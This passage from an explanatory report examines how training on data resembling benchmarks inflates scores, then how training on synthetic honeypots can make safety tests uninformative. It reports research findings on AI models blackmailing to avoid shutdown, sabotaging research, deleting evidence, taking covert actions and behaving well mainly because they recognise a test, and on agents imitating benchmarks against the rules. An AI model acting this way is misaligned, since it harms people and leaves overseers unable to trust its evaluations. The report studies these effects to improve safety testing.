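The MuSR items in this experiment are long murder mysteries with two suspects. A program generates each story from a tree of facts about matters such as motive, means and opportunity. To make semantic duplicates, the researchers generated a new story from the same tree, sometimes after changing facts that do not affect the answer. Training on any of these versions raised scores about as much as training on exact copies, and scores rose as much on the unseen half as on the seen half. Memorizing answers cannot explain the gain on the unseen half, so Olmo had become better at murder mysteries of this type.

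Some of the improvement came from the quality of the worked reasoning. When the researchers used a weaker teacher, GPT-4.1 mini, Olmo reached about 82% instead of 86% or 87%.

It is harder to say whether Olmo became a better reasoner in general. Its score stayed flat on TrueDetective, another set of detective puzzles, but it had scored only 28% before training, close to the 24% or so expected from random guessing. Spiesberger and colleagues call their result shallow generalization, but they accept that a flat score on such a control is only weak evidence that nothing carried over.

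#### ZebraLogic

ZebraLogic consists of logic-grid puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house. The researchers paraphrased the puzzles, shuffled the clues and swapped categories, such as colours for shapes. Paraphrasing alone raised accuracy on the seen half by about two points and left it roughly unchanged on the unseen half. All three changes together lowered accuracy by almost nine points on both halves. The researchers tentatively suggest that the combined changes made the training puzzles, and Claude's reasoning about them, too different from the real ones.

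Only exact copies clearly helped, and even that result is hard to interpret. Olmo's reinforcement learning data already contained at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set word for word, an error the Olmo team has since fixed. The model had therefore trained on many of the "unseen" puzzles before the experiment began. The control is also weak, because ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, which practice at logic grids would not obviously help with.

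#### MBPP

The gain carried over most clearly in the programming experiment. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP's short Python exercises raised accuracy by 7 points on the unseen half of MBPP and by almost 12 on HumanEval, a separate set of Python problems. Training on exact duplicates raised accuracy on the seen half by 17 points, but hardly changed it on the unseen half and lowered it on HumanEval.

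The training material may explain the difference. Claude's solutions to each exercise took different approaches and had a comment explaining each line. A good programming course might offer much the same thing, so the model could plausibly have learned some programming from it. The figures need some caution because each score has a standard error of three to four points and Olmo's earlier training data contained semantic duplicates of every MBPP item.

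MBPP and HumanEval both ask for short Python functions, so they are also much more alike than ZebraLogic and ARC-Challenge are, and a skill learned on one should help with the other. The three experiments therefore cannot show that programming data generalizes better than puzzle data. The programming experiment may have had the only control that could detect a wider gain.

#### Text that is merely similar

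Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned Olmo on items from its own training corpus that had vectors close to those of the benchmark items but were not duplicates. This raised MBPP accuracy by only about 2 points, and ZebraLogic accuracy fell from 36.9% to 22.9%. MuSR accuracy ended at 68.6% or 65.3%, depending on which part of the corpus the items came from. A shared topic therefore does not explain the gains from duplicates.

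Training data can still raise the score on a test item without duplicating it. Olmo's post-training data contains nothing like a MuSR mystery, so even the closest text in it was not very similar. Results on the unseen half of MuSR are a better guide to the effect of original lookalike data. The mysteries in the training set came from different logic trees than the unseen test items, yet accuracy on those items rose by about 20 points. On the ladder of closeness, the training mysteries were roughly new instances from the same template. A developer could probably get much of the same gain by writing new mysteries without looking at the test portion.

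### A realistic amount of duplication

In those experiments, Olmo trained on duplicates alone, whereas a developer would normally mix them with a lot of other data. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore estimated how often duplicates occur in practice. In Olmo's corpus, about 4 in every 10,000 training examples were semantic duplicates of any given MBPP item. They applied this rate to MuSR and trained three base models, each in three versions.

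The clean version trained on 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples. The second version trained on 9,500 of those examples and 500 semantic duplicates, four for each of the 125 items in the seen half. The third version had 500 exact copies in place of the semantic duplicates. The table shows accuracy on the unseen half after ten passes through the data.

| Base model | Clean data | With semantic duplicates | With exact duplicates |
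|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Training on semantic duplicates raised scores on the unseen half by 10 to 11 points compared with training on clean data. Memorization and lookalike data need different checks. After training on exact copies, both Qwen models scored 99% or more on the seen half, so comparing the two halves would make the copying obvious. With semantic duplicates, the halves were only 3 to 7 points apart.

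The Olmo result is less solid than the other two. Guessing between two suspects gives about 50% accuracy, so the clean Olmo model barely did better than chance. After five passes, its accuracy was 57.4%, slightly higher than that of the version with semantic duplicates. Part of the final gap came from the clean model getting worse.

The rate is also only partly realistic. Duplicates of MBPP items occur naturally in ordinary code. Duplicates of MuSR mysteries rarely occur by chance, and the researchers found none in the parts of Olmo's corpus that they searched. They duplicated every seen item at once, so one training example in twenty was a murder mystery. A developer targeting a benchmark could easily reach that proportion, but training data would probably reach it by accident only for common kinds of task.

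Olmo's score on TrueDetective again stayed flat, near chance. The Qwen3 model trained with semantic duplicates improved modestly, which suggests that some of the gain may carry over to TrueDetective when a model is capable enough to show it.

### Measuring inflation against a baseline

A model may score lower on a second test simply because that test is harder, as may be the case with Tulu 3 and the successor to IFEval. Thankaraj and colleagues, who presented their work at the ICML conference in 2026, deal with this by measuring how much the gap grows. Their Inflation Score compares a benchmark with a held-out set that tests the same capability, both for a model that trained on extra synthetic data and for a baseline model that did not. Written out, the definition is:

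> Inflation Score = (B₁ − H₁) − (B₀ − H₀)

B is accuracy on the benchmark and H is accuracy on the held-out set. The subscript 1 marks the model with the extra data and 0 marks the baseline. If the held-out set is a little harder for both models, the difference appears in both brackets and cancels out.

Suppose a baseline model scores 60% on a benchmark and 58% on the held-out set, a gap of 2 points. The table shows three ways extra data might change the scores. All the numbers are invented.

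| Invented case | Benchmark | Held-out set | Gap | Inflation Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no extra data | 60 | 58 | 2 | – |
| Broad gain | 80 | 78 | 2 | 0 |
| Mostly narrow gain | 80 | 62 | 18 | 16 |
| Narrow gain with a loss elsewhere | 70 | 52 | 18 | 16 |

The last two cases have the same Inflation Score, although the model became slightly better at the general task in one and worse in the other. The Inflation Score measures how lopsided a gain is, so a reader also needs the held-out result to know whether ability went up. Part of a gain can be real even when the Inflation Score is above zero. In the second invented case, 4 of the 20 points carried over.

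Thankaraj and colleagues applied the measure to models of several sizes and found that lookalike data can inflate a benchmark score as much as training on the test set itself. A developer therefore can't easily defend a score by saying that no test item entered training. Spiesberger and colleagues found a similar effect on MuSR, where semantic duplicates raised the score as much as exact copies.

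#### The same sums in a factory

To find out what the models had learned, Thankaraj and colleagues wrote Factory-GSM, a version of GSM8K that keeps the structure of each solution but changes the surface context. An invented item in this style might read: "A plant packs 4 crates with 12 valves each. An inspector rejects 9 valves. How many can the plant ship?" The arithmetic is the same as in the problem about Maya's pencils, so a model that has learned to solve that kind of problem should solve both.

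Models that had trained on lookalike data did substantially worse on Factory-GSM. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had learned shortcuts specific to the benchmark instead of robust reasoning. Each rewritten problem is a semantic duplicate of a GSM8K item, and so very close to it on the ladder, which means that a large drop shows the gain was narrow.

A drop on rewritten questions can have other causes, though. The GSM-Symbolic paper (2025) reported that altering maths questions made scores collapse, and presented this as evidence that language models match patterns instead of reasoning. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a rerun of the test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Scores dropped again, but by far less after excluding questions where the added detail, meant to be irrelevant, might affect the answer. Some models had apparently treated the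 detail as relevant, which was reasonable.

Factory-GSM changes the setting of a problem, so it may avoid that trap, but a rewritten problem can still be harder to read. It therefore helps to compare the model trained on lookalike data with a baseline model on the same rewritten test. If both scores drop by 10 points, the rewrite is harder. If the baseline's score drops by 2 points and the other model's by 15, the lookalike data is the likely cause.

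Rewritten tests can also understate inflation. *LeakScale* (2026) built tasks around private facts that a model cannot work out for itself, so any gain has to come from exposure in training. It compared matched versions of models from two families, trained with and without that exposure. Exposure raised scores on the exact tasks by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points across two kinds of task, and it also raised scores in all eight measurements that used reformulated tasks. Some of the advantage can therefore survive rewording, and a control made by rewording the benchmark will miss that part.

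#### Models on the market

The controlled experiments show the effects lookalike data can have, but there is less evidence of its effects on released models because outsiders usually don't know what those models trained on. Thankaraj and colleagues audited 46 models with public weights and found patterns similar to those in their experiments.

In an earlier study, Scale Labs tested models on GSM1k, a new set of problems written to resemble GSM8K in style and complexity. Many models, including some from the Phi and Mistral families, scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the GPT and Claude models of the time did about as well on both. Models more likely to reproduce GSM8K problems tended to have larger gaps, although the relationship was loose. The researchers interpreted this as partial memorization. The study is better evidence about copied items than about imitations, because a model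 that had practised thousands of invented problems in the same style could do well on both tests.

More recent models show a comparable pattern in programming. MaxxBench (Lo and Lo, 2026) slightly changes the requirements or starting code of familiar benchmark tasks, and high scores then fall sharply. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reproduces the study and treats the drop as a sign of overfitting to particular tasks. But the paper also reports traces of leaked tests. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions for a music task, the model gave all four vocal ranges that a hidden test checked, although the instructions did not contain them. A fall in scores on altered tasks is therefore not enough to show whether a developer trained on imitations of a test or on the test itself.

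### What happened when every model prepared equally

Before researchers studied lookalike data under that name, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues investigated whether practice at the test task explained apparent progress between generations of models. They compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023, a date they chose because developers had by then begun to report practices such as adding question-and-answer data to pretraining. With the same pretraining computation, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

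The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice questions, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each test, a difference that was not statistically significant. The older models gained far more from the fine-tuning, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on plenty of similar material.

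Models with more pretraining computation still scored higher after the heavy fine-tuning, so it did not simply push all models to the same level. But the difference between old and new models of similar size and training disappeared.

The researchers also tested their explanation by trying to recreate the newer generation's lead among older models. They trained some older models on the practice material and left others as they were. The trained models then led the others by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to the newer generation's lead. When the researchers trained both groups further on practice material, the lead vanished again.

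#### Changing only the question format

Another of their experiments separates knowledge from familiarity with the format. The tests ARC and HellaSwag are usually scored by checking which answer a model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. With this scoring, newer and older models did about equally well. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as lettered multiple choice, like MMLU's, the newer models scored 12 points higher than the older ones on ARC and 11 points higher on HellaSwag.

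The reverse change, removing the lettered options from MMLU, cut the newer models' lead from about 7 points to less than 1. Both versions tested the same knowledge, so most of the newer models' lead came from being better at answering multiple-choice questions, not from knowing more.

Practice on 600,000 maths problems may well make a model better at maths, and comparing equally prepared models on GSM8K does not rule that out. The comparison does show that other developers could have had the same gain from the same cheap practice, so the score was not evidence of a better underlying model. This matters to a company that wants to fine-tune a base model for its own purposes.

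#### Effects on rankings

Equal preparation changed the ranking of model families. Qwen 1.5 had looked clearly better than Llama 2, and the Pythia models had scored no better than chance on either test. After the same preparation, all three families improved at a similar rate as computation increased, and none was clearly ahead. By the researchers' measure, progress since November 2023 shrank sixfold. They compare such preparation to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave runners an advantage. The organizers did not ban it, and other athletes took it up.

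*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a way to prepare models equally without a practice set, which removes one of the practical obstacles. Each model goes through a short round of reinforcement learning at test time. When the researchers tested models directly, the rankings on GSM8K differed from those on MathQA, another mathematics benchmark. After the preparation, the two rankings agreed much more closely. This is a useful sign, since two tests of roughly the same ability should rank models similarly.

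*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) seems to contradict these findings, because it concludes that contamination rarely changes which model comes first. That conclusion applies to copied test items and does not answer the question that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues raised. The study compares how 47 released models do on original test items and on paraphrases of them, which is a good way to find memorized wording. But a model that has practised on many imitations should do well on the paraphrases too, so the comparison would largely miss the effect of lookalike data. The study also uses models that trained on a benchmark's own training portion as its uncontaminated reference.

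### Training on Chatbot Arena data

Chatbot Arena is the best-known test whose questions constantly change, a feature that people sometimes expect to make this kind of preparation less effective. Visitors type any question, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site ranks the models by these votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) tested how much a developer could gain from training on earlier Arena conversations.

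The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model from the company Cohere three times, with the same settings and amount of data. Arena conversations made up none of the training data in the first run, 30% in the second and 70% in the third. The researchers then tested each model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. GPT-4o judged each model's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

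| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, even though the researchers had not tried to find the best mixture. MMLU accuracy fell slightly. The researchers conclude that the gains are "highly specific" and not a broader improvement.

The first half of the result is strong. Repetition among Arena questions helps explain it, because training on old questions prepares a model for new ones. Of the prompts in the researchers' December 2024 sample, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% when near-duplicates are included.

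The evidence that the gain is narrow is weaker. MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, while ArenaHard tests whether a judge prefers a model's written answers. A model could become much better at writing helpful answers without learning new facts. A better control would have been another test of open-ended answers, with questions from people who do not use the Arena.

Such a control might show a smaller gain. Arena users are disproportionately software developers, and the site limits the length of prompts. A sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mentioned Chaucer. A model that has adapted to these users may be less well adapted to a hospital or a law firm, but the experiment did not measure how much less.

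The training data in this experiment came from real conversations, so it was not strictly lookalike data. But the researchers point out that developers can instead use a small sample of conversations to generate synthetic data that closely resembles them. Access to samples was very unequal. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of the Arena data. Someone comparing two models on the leaderboard could not tell how much each had been trained for the Arena.

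### When a gain carries over

There is fairly good evidence that lookalike data can raise a score by 10 or 20 points, including on test items that the training data did not duplicate. The evidence is less conclusive about whether ability also rises, which depends on what the data teaches and on what the reader takes the score to mean.

Gains seem more likely to carry over when the training data demonstrates a skill in varied ways, as the different Python solutions did, than when a model can score higher by learning the form of the test, such as lettered answers or the usual settings of GSM8K problems. This pattern is tentative because it comes from a handful of experiments, most of them on small models. The ZebraLogic results also show that lookalike data may not even raise scores on the test it imitates.

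A sudden rise in a benchmark score does not show that a developer used lookalike data, either. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) describes synthetic data that raised a model's score on GSM8K, a maths benchmark. The researchers split the data by similarity to GSM8K items and trained a separate model on each part. Both parts produced nearly the same gain, even though one had no measurable similarity to the benchmark, so synthetic data can evidently improve a maths score without imitating the test.

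To interpret a gain, a reader needs to know which benchmarks the developer imitated, so they can choose a control from the others. The reader also needs to know what the data had in common with the test. A developer that borrowed only the subject needs different evidence that ability improved than one that borrowed the template, answer format or scoring rule.

Existing overlap checks give only part of this information. The appendix to *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* lists every benchmark the developers compared with their training tasks and the text they used from each, which is more than most readers get. But the comparison leaves out reference answers and private scoring criteria, so it could miss a training task that borrowed only a benchmark's scoring rule or only its format.

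The most direct evidence would come from training one model with the lookalike data and one without it, then testing both on the imitated benchmark and a suitable control. Developers of large models will not want to train everything twice, but they could run the comparison on a small model or for one stage of training, which can take little compute. Each of the realistic MuSR runs by Spiesberger and colleagues took 5 to 8 hours on a single GH200 chip. A small model may not respond to the data exactly as a large one does, but the comparison would still be more informative than the benchmark score alone.

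A good control works only for a while. *GSM-SEM* (2026) warns that fixed variants of a benchmark can become targets for memorization once they are public, and proposes generating fresh variants that change the facts of a problem as well as its wording. Factory-GSM could also stop being a fair control if developers start to imitate it. The list of imitated benchmarks therefore has to be specific to each model, because a test that was a fair control for one release may be imitated in the training data for the next.

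## Does training on lookalike safety tests spoil the safety result?

Training a model on imitations of a safety test can make that test's result much less informative, even if it also makes the model somewhat safer. In the best-documented case, Anthropic trained Claude models on synthetic honeypots until the models almost stopped misbehaving in the real honeypot tests, but this did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate audit. Other kinds of safety training have generalised better, mostly when they were varied or explained the reasons for good behaviour.

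### Why safety results are different

A developer that finds its model blackmailing someone in a test should train the model not to. Few people would object to that, though many object to training for a higher maths score. The problem is that the developer then uses the same test to show that the training worked.

Safety tests are also easier to pass for the wrong reason. A model that recognises a honeypot can pass by behaving well whenever a scene looks staged, whereas recognising a GSM8K problem doesn't help a model solve it unless it has memorised the answer. Ordinary use is less likely to expose a misleading safety result, too. A firm soon notices if its coding agent can't code, but it may use an assistant for years before the assistant has both a motive and an opportunity for blackmail.

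Training can improve the models and still weaken the test. In a hypothetical case, half of all models have a dangerous tendency, and 95% of the sound models and 20% of the faulty ones pass a honeypot test. Lookalike training may then repair some of the faulty models, but it also raises the share of faulty models that pass to 90%.

| Invented case | Sound models before the test | Faulty models that pass | Sound models among those that pass |
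|---|---|---|---|
| No lookalike training | 50% | 20% | 83% |
| Training changes only behaviour on the test | 50% | 90% | 51% |
| Training also repairs half of the faulty models | 75% | 90% | 76% |
| Training repairs nine in ten of the faulty models | 95% | 90% | 95% |

In the third case, the models are safer than they would have been without the training. But a pass is almost uninformative, because it raises the chance that a model is sound only from 75% to 76%. In the last case, a pass is just as uninformative, but nearly all the models are sound. To tell these cases apart, a regulator needs evidence of how the model behaves in situations that the training did not imitate.

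### Anthropic's honeypot experiments

In 2025 Anthropic published a set of fictional scenarios in which models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempts to fix this and attributes the behaviour largely to a gap in training. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models was ordinary chat, while the scenarios gave the model tools and left it to act by itself. A developer that noticed this gap might reasonably fill it with scenarios much like the tests, without meaning to inflate its score.

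The researchers began with what they call "training against the eval". They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios structured like the tests. Each gave the assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing AI system. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different versions of this data and measured how often it misbehaved on average across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

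| Training data | Approximate size | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Synthetic honeypots in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Synthetic honeypots with better-reasoned responses | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set with better-reasoned responses | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Conversations giving advice on ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

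The first training set contained about 10,000 transcripts of situations very similar to those in the safety test. A language model had checked that the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave in every transcript. Training on this set removed only about a third of the bad behaviour.

To improve the responses, the researchers gave Claude extra instructions while it wrote them, then deleted the instructions before training. The most effective instructions were to acknowledge uncertainty, act openly and leave final decisions to humans. Claude had already been declining to misbehave, but now it explained more often why the action would be wrong. In one example, it objected that changing performance data would falsify records. Training on these responses cut the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the data cut it to about 1%.

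#### Advice instead of honeypots

In the advice conversations, a user faces the dilemma and asks the assistant for advice, whereas in a honeypot the assistant faces the dilemma itself and can act on it. In a honeypot set at the hypothetical shipping firm described earlier, the assistant could use the manager's embarrassing email to save itself. In an advice conversation on the same subject, an employee might ask whether to use such an email to keep a job. The assistant would have no tools to use and would not be under threat.

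The advice set matched the result of the largest honeypot set with about one twenty-eighth of the data. It was also compared with the 30-million-token and 85-million-token honeypot sets on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a broader range of behaviour. The advice set produced the best overall score for misaligned behaviour.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on close imitations of the evaluation is risky because it can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment without substantially reducing misalignment in general". Released models fit this conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on synthetic honeypots, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations very different from that training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments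 because the two models differ in many other ways.

#### How much of the difference comes from resemblance

The experiments do not isolate resemblance as the cause. Claude drafted each advice conversation, then rewrote the response to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%, worse than with the plainest honeypot data. The quality of the reasoning evidently matters a lot, whether or not the data resembles the test. A cleaner experiment would rewrite honeypots and advice conversations with equal care, then compare the resulting models on the audit.

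The advice-trained model's honeypot score also deserves some caution. The researchers tried many datasets and could see which ones lowered the score, so nostalgebraist's criticism of repeated testing during training applies. The model's better audit result is therefore stronger evidence for the advice data than its 1% honeypot score.

### Evaluation awareness

Training on synthetic honeypots can teach a model that it should not exploit people. It can also teach the model that certain kinds of scenes are tests, in which it should behave well. Both lessons lead to the same responses and earn the same reward, so the training doesn't favor either one.

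The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes two ways of measuring whether a model recognises a test. Researchers can ask the model to tell evaluations from real use, which measures its ability to recognise a test. They can also count how often it mentions being in a test unprompted, which shows that the idea came up during the task. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and neither measure shows how recognition affects behaviour.

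#### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model took deceptive actions only twice in about 52,000 runs of the company's blackmail, sabotage and framing honeypots. The model was also much more likely than earlier models to say that it might be in a test.

Outside testers noticed the same thing. The AI Security Institute found that an early snapshot mentioned being in an evaluation in 16.6% of the institute's scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo Research found clear references to testing in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. Apollo observed no strategic deception in the snapshot but could not rule out that awareness of the tests was part of the reason.

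The model had not obviously become better at spotting tests, since it did about as well as its predecessors when the Institute asked it directly to tell evaluations from real use. Anthropic suggested that the model could recognise tests near the start of its later training, and that training made this recognition more prominent. The company did not have a full explanation but suspected a link to the safety training it had added on behaviours similar to those in the tests. During that later training, the model had made remarks such as "This is a test of whether I will", followed by the particular temptation.

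Anthropic's researchers then examined the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity down into thousands of patterns called features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. They compared an early snapshot with the final model. On a set of synthetic honeypots very similar to those in training, a feature for fake or suspicious content grew most, and one for machine-generated text also grew. The researchers measured both features on the prompts alone, so the model's own remarks about testing could not account for the change.

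The researchers suppressed this recognition to find out whether it affected the model's actions. They identified 14 directions in the model's internal activity that seemed related to testing or fiction. For one, they compared the activity produced by a sentence saying the assistant was being tested with that produced by a sentence saying it was having a conversation. Then, while the model took the tests, they pushed its activity away from each direction in turn.

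| Test | Responses that mention testing, normally | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions with recognition suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots like those in training | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Suppressing ten random features on the synthetic honeypots produced no misaligned actions, so interfering with the model does not by itself explain the result. In one scenario, the model worked for a company that had been secretly sharing its techniques with students, and a compliance scan was about to reveal the model's part in it. Normally the model refused to delete the evidence. With one of the testing directions suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Its normal response had not mentioned a test, which suggests that recognizing a test can affect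 a model's behavior even when the response doesn't mention it.

The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the synthetic honeypots. If suppressing recognition brings Sonnet 4.5 back to 8% or 9%, recognition could account for up to four-fifths of its improvement over Sonnet 4 on that test. On research sabotage, where Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time, recognition would account for only a small part. Both estimates are probably too high, because they use the most harmful of 14 directions and suppression may also have damaged the model's reasoning. They are also imprecise, because the first test had only 100 prompts and the second only 50.

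The effect was largest on the test most similar to the training data, as expected if lookalike training had taught the model to treat such scenes as tests. But the comparison covers only three tests, and they differ in other ways. The model may also have had more genuine misbehaviour left to uncover in some scenarios than in others.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind drew a stronger conclusion in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Nanda joked that Anthropic seemed to have "magically solved alignment", and said the model got perfect scores simply because it realised it was in a test. Anthropic's own results support a more moderate reading. Even with recognition suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved no more than the older models, and usually less. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 sometimes did worse than Sonnet 4 under the same treatment, so later training had apparently improved the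 model in ways that did not depend on recognising tests.

Anthropic also found no sign that the model was trying to fool its evaluators. When it misbehaved under suppression, it mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading situations instead of pursuing its own goals. The company says that suspecting a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles. Even so, the test result is misleading if that reminder is missing in real use.

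#### Claude Opus 4.5

For its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed the training it suspected of making the problem worse. The model's *System Card* (2025) says it was never trained on prompts resembling honeypots designed to elicit seriously misaligned actions. Anthropic used conversations about users' dilemmas instead.

Honeypot training does not seem to be the only cause of evaluation awareness. If it were, Opus 4.5 should have mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5. An early snapshot did, but the rate rose during training until it was about the same as Sonnet 4.5's. Anthropic could not fully determine why, but its best guess is that training the model to think carefully about the motives behind a prompt also encouraged it to consider that someone might be testing it.

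Recognising a test seemed to affect Opus 4.5's behaviour less than Sonnet 4.5's. When researchers suppressed this recognition, Opus 4.5's behaviour did not change in the research sabotage and framing tests, and blackmail increased slightly under some of the interventions. Misaligned behaviour rose modestly in broader automated audits, but suppressing random features also raised it, by a smaller amount. Anthropic judged the influence of recognition noticeably weaker in Opus 4.5, but warned that it had used somewhat different directions and tests for the two models.

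Two models could mention being tested equally often but rely on recognizing tests to different degrees. Removing lookalike data may have reduced that reliance in Opus 4.5, but Anthropic changed many other things between the models, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. A statement such as "we did not train on honeypots" would not settle whether a safety result is sound. Anthropic stopped treating the three honeypot tests as its main evidence about this kind of risk because models still showed so much awareness of being tested.

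Counting how often models remark on being tested may also become less useful. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much more capable than earlier Claude models of solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If models do more of their reasoning silently, a low rate of such remarks will be weaker evidence that they haven't noticed the test.

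### Training on some scenarios and testing on others

A developer can reduce the problem by testing its model on situations quite unlike those it trained on. OpenAI and Apollo Research took this approach in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, as a stand-in for scheming.

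The researchers wrote a short set of principles against covert action. They then used synthetic scenarios that gave two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, a chance to act covertly, and trained the models to consider the principles before acting. This method, called deliberative alignment, taught the models reasons as well as actions, much like the better versions of Anthropic's data.

They then tested the models on 26 evaluations, containing more than 180 environments, that differed from the training scenarios. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. This is much better evidence than a similar fall on near-copies of the training data would have been, because it shows that training on staged scenarios can change behaviour well beyond those scenarios. The result counts against treating every use of such data as a way to pass the test.

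The tests may still not have been different enough from the training scenarios. A new scenario can have a new setting, new tools and a new temptation and still look like a test. In their written reasoning, the models often mentioned that they might be in an alignment evaluation. The researchers found that raising this awareness reduced covert actions and lowering it increased them, so they could not rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement. Some serious misbehaviour also remained after the training.

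The held-out test Anthropic used for its advice data has the same limitation. Changing the scenarios can show that a model has learned more than the details of its training set. But to show that the model would behave the same way outside tests, researchers also need scenarios it cannot distinguish from real use, or a way to suppress its recognition that it is being tested.

### When safety training carries over

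Later experiments suggest that breadth matters at least as much as whether the training data resembles a test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy and susceptibility to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules). For each fault, the agents had up to 48 hours to propose training methods, see how the trained model scored on three to five safety benchmarks, and try again.

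The scoring rewarded progress on all the benchmarks together. For each one, the researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

> Share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

They combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the root. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two jailbreak benchmarks and none of it on a third, an ordinary average gives 53%, but the geometric mean gives zero. An agent therefore gained nothing by perfecting the model's response to one kind of attack while making no progress on another.

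For each of the ten faults, the best method also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen. In audits that simulated conversations of up to five turns, the trained models did better than the originals on almost every fault, and the gains appeared in larger models too. But when agents worked towards only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over.

That last result is striking because the rules barred the agents from using benchmark data. The agents knew the benchmarks' names and scores but never saw the test items. Repeatedly adjusting towards a single score was apparently enough to produce a narrow repair.

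Chen and colleagues also treated lookalike data as cheating. They monitored 1,601 of the agents' runs and excluded the 2.4% that broke the rules, including some in which the agent had built training data to imitate the benchmark it was trying to improve on. The scores were meant to show whether the agents had found good methods, and imitating the benchmark would have made the scores useless for that purpose. Training on lookalike tests creates much the same problem for a company that reports a honeypot score as evidence of safety.

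#### Training that looks nothing like the test

Developers could avoid lookalike data and teach good behaviour more generally. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AI systems behaving well. In one set of experiments, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers also found a small but significant improvement on the honeypots when they added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary chat training, even though the tools were no use for the task.

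Other researchers have had less success with similar methods, which they call alignment midtraining because the training comes between pretraining and the later stages. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, models trained on documents about misaligned AI behaved worse in settings close to those documents. The effect tended to disappear after reasoning training, and it did not carry over to more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, where models trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored about the same as those trained on documents about misaligned AI.

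*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) also reports mixed results. The method helped under favourable conditions but generalized inconsistently to behaviours the training had not demonstrated. A small amount of conflicting data later in training could also override its effect. The main experiments used one fairly simple setting and usually a single training run for each condition, so they do not show that the method fails in general. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their success may depend on details of Anthropic's training.

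These disappointing results make lookalike training more understandable, since a developer may turn to it because more general methods have not fixed the fault. The results also make independent tests more important, because it is hard to predict from the data alone how widely a fix will generalize. Lindsey, writing in December 2026 after another year of this work at Anthropic, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

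#### Faults that survive in particular contexts

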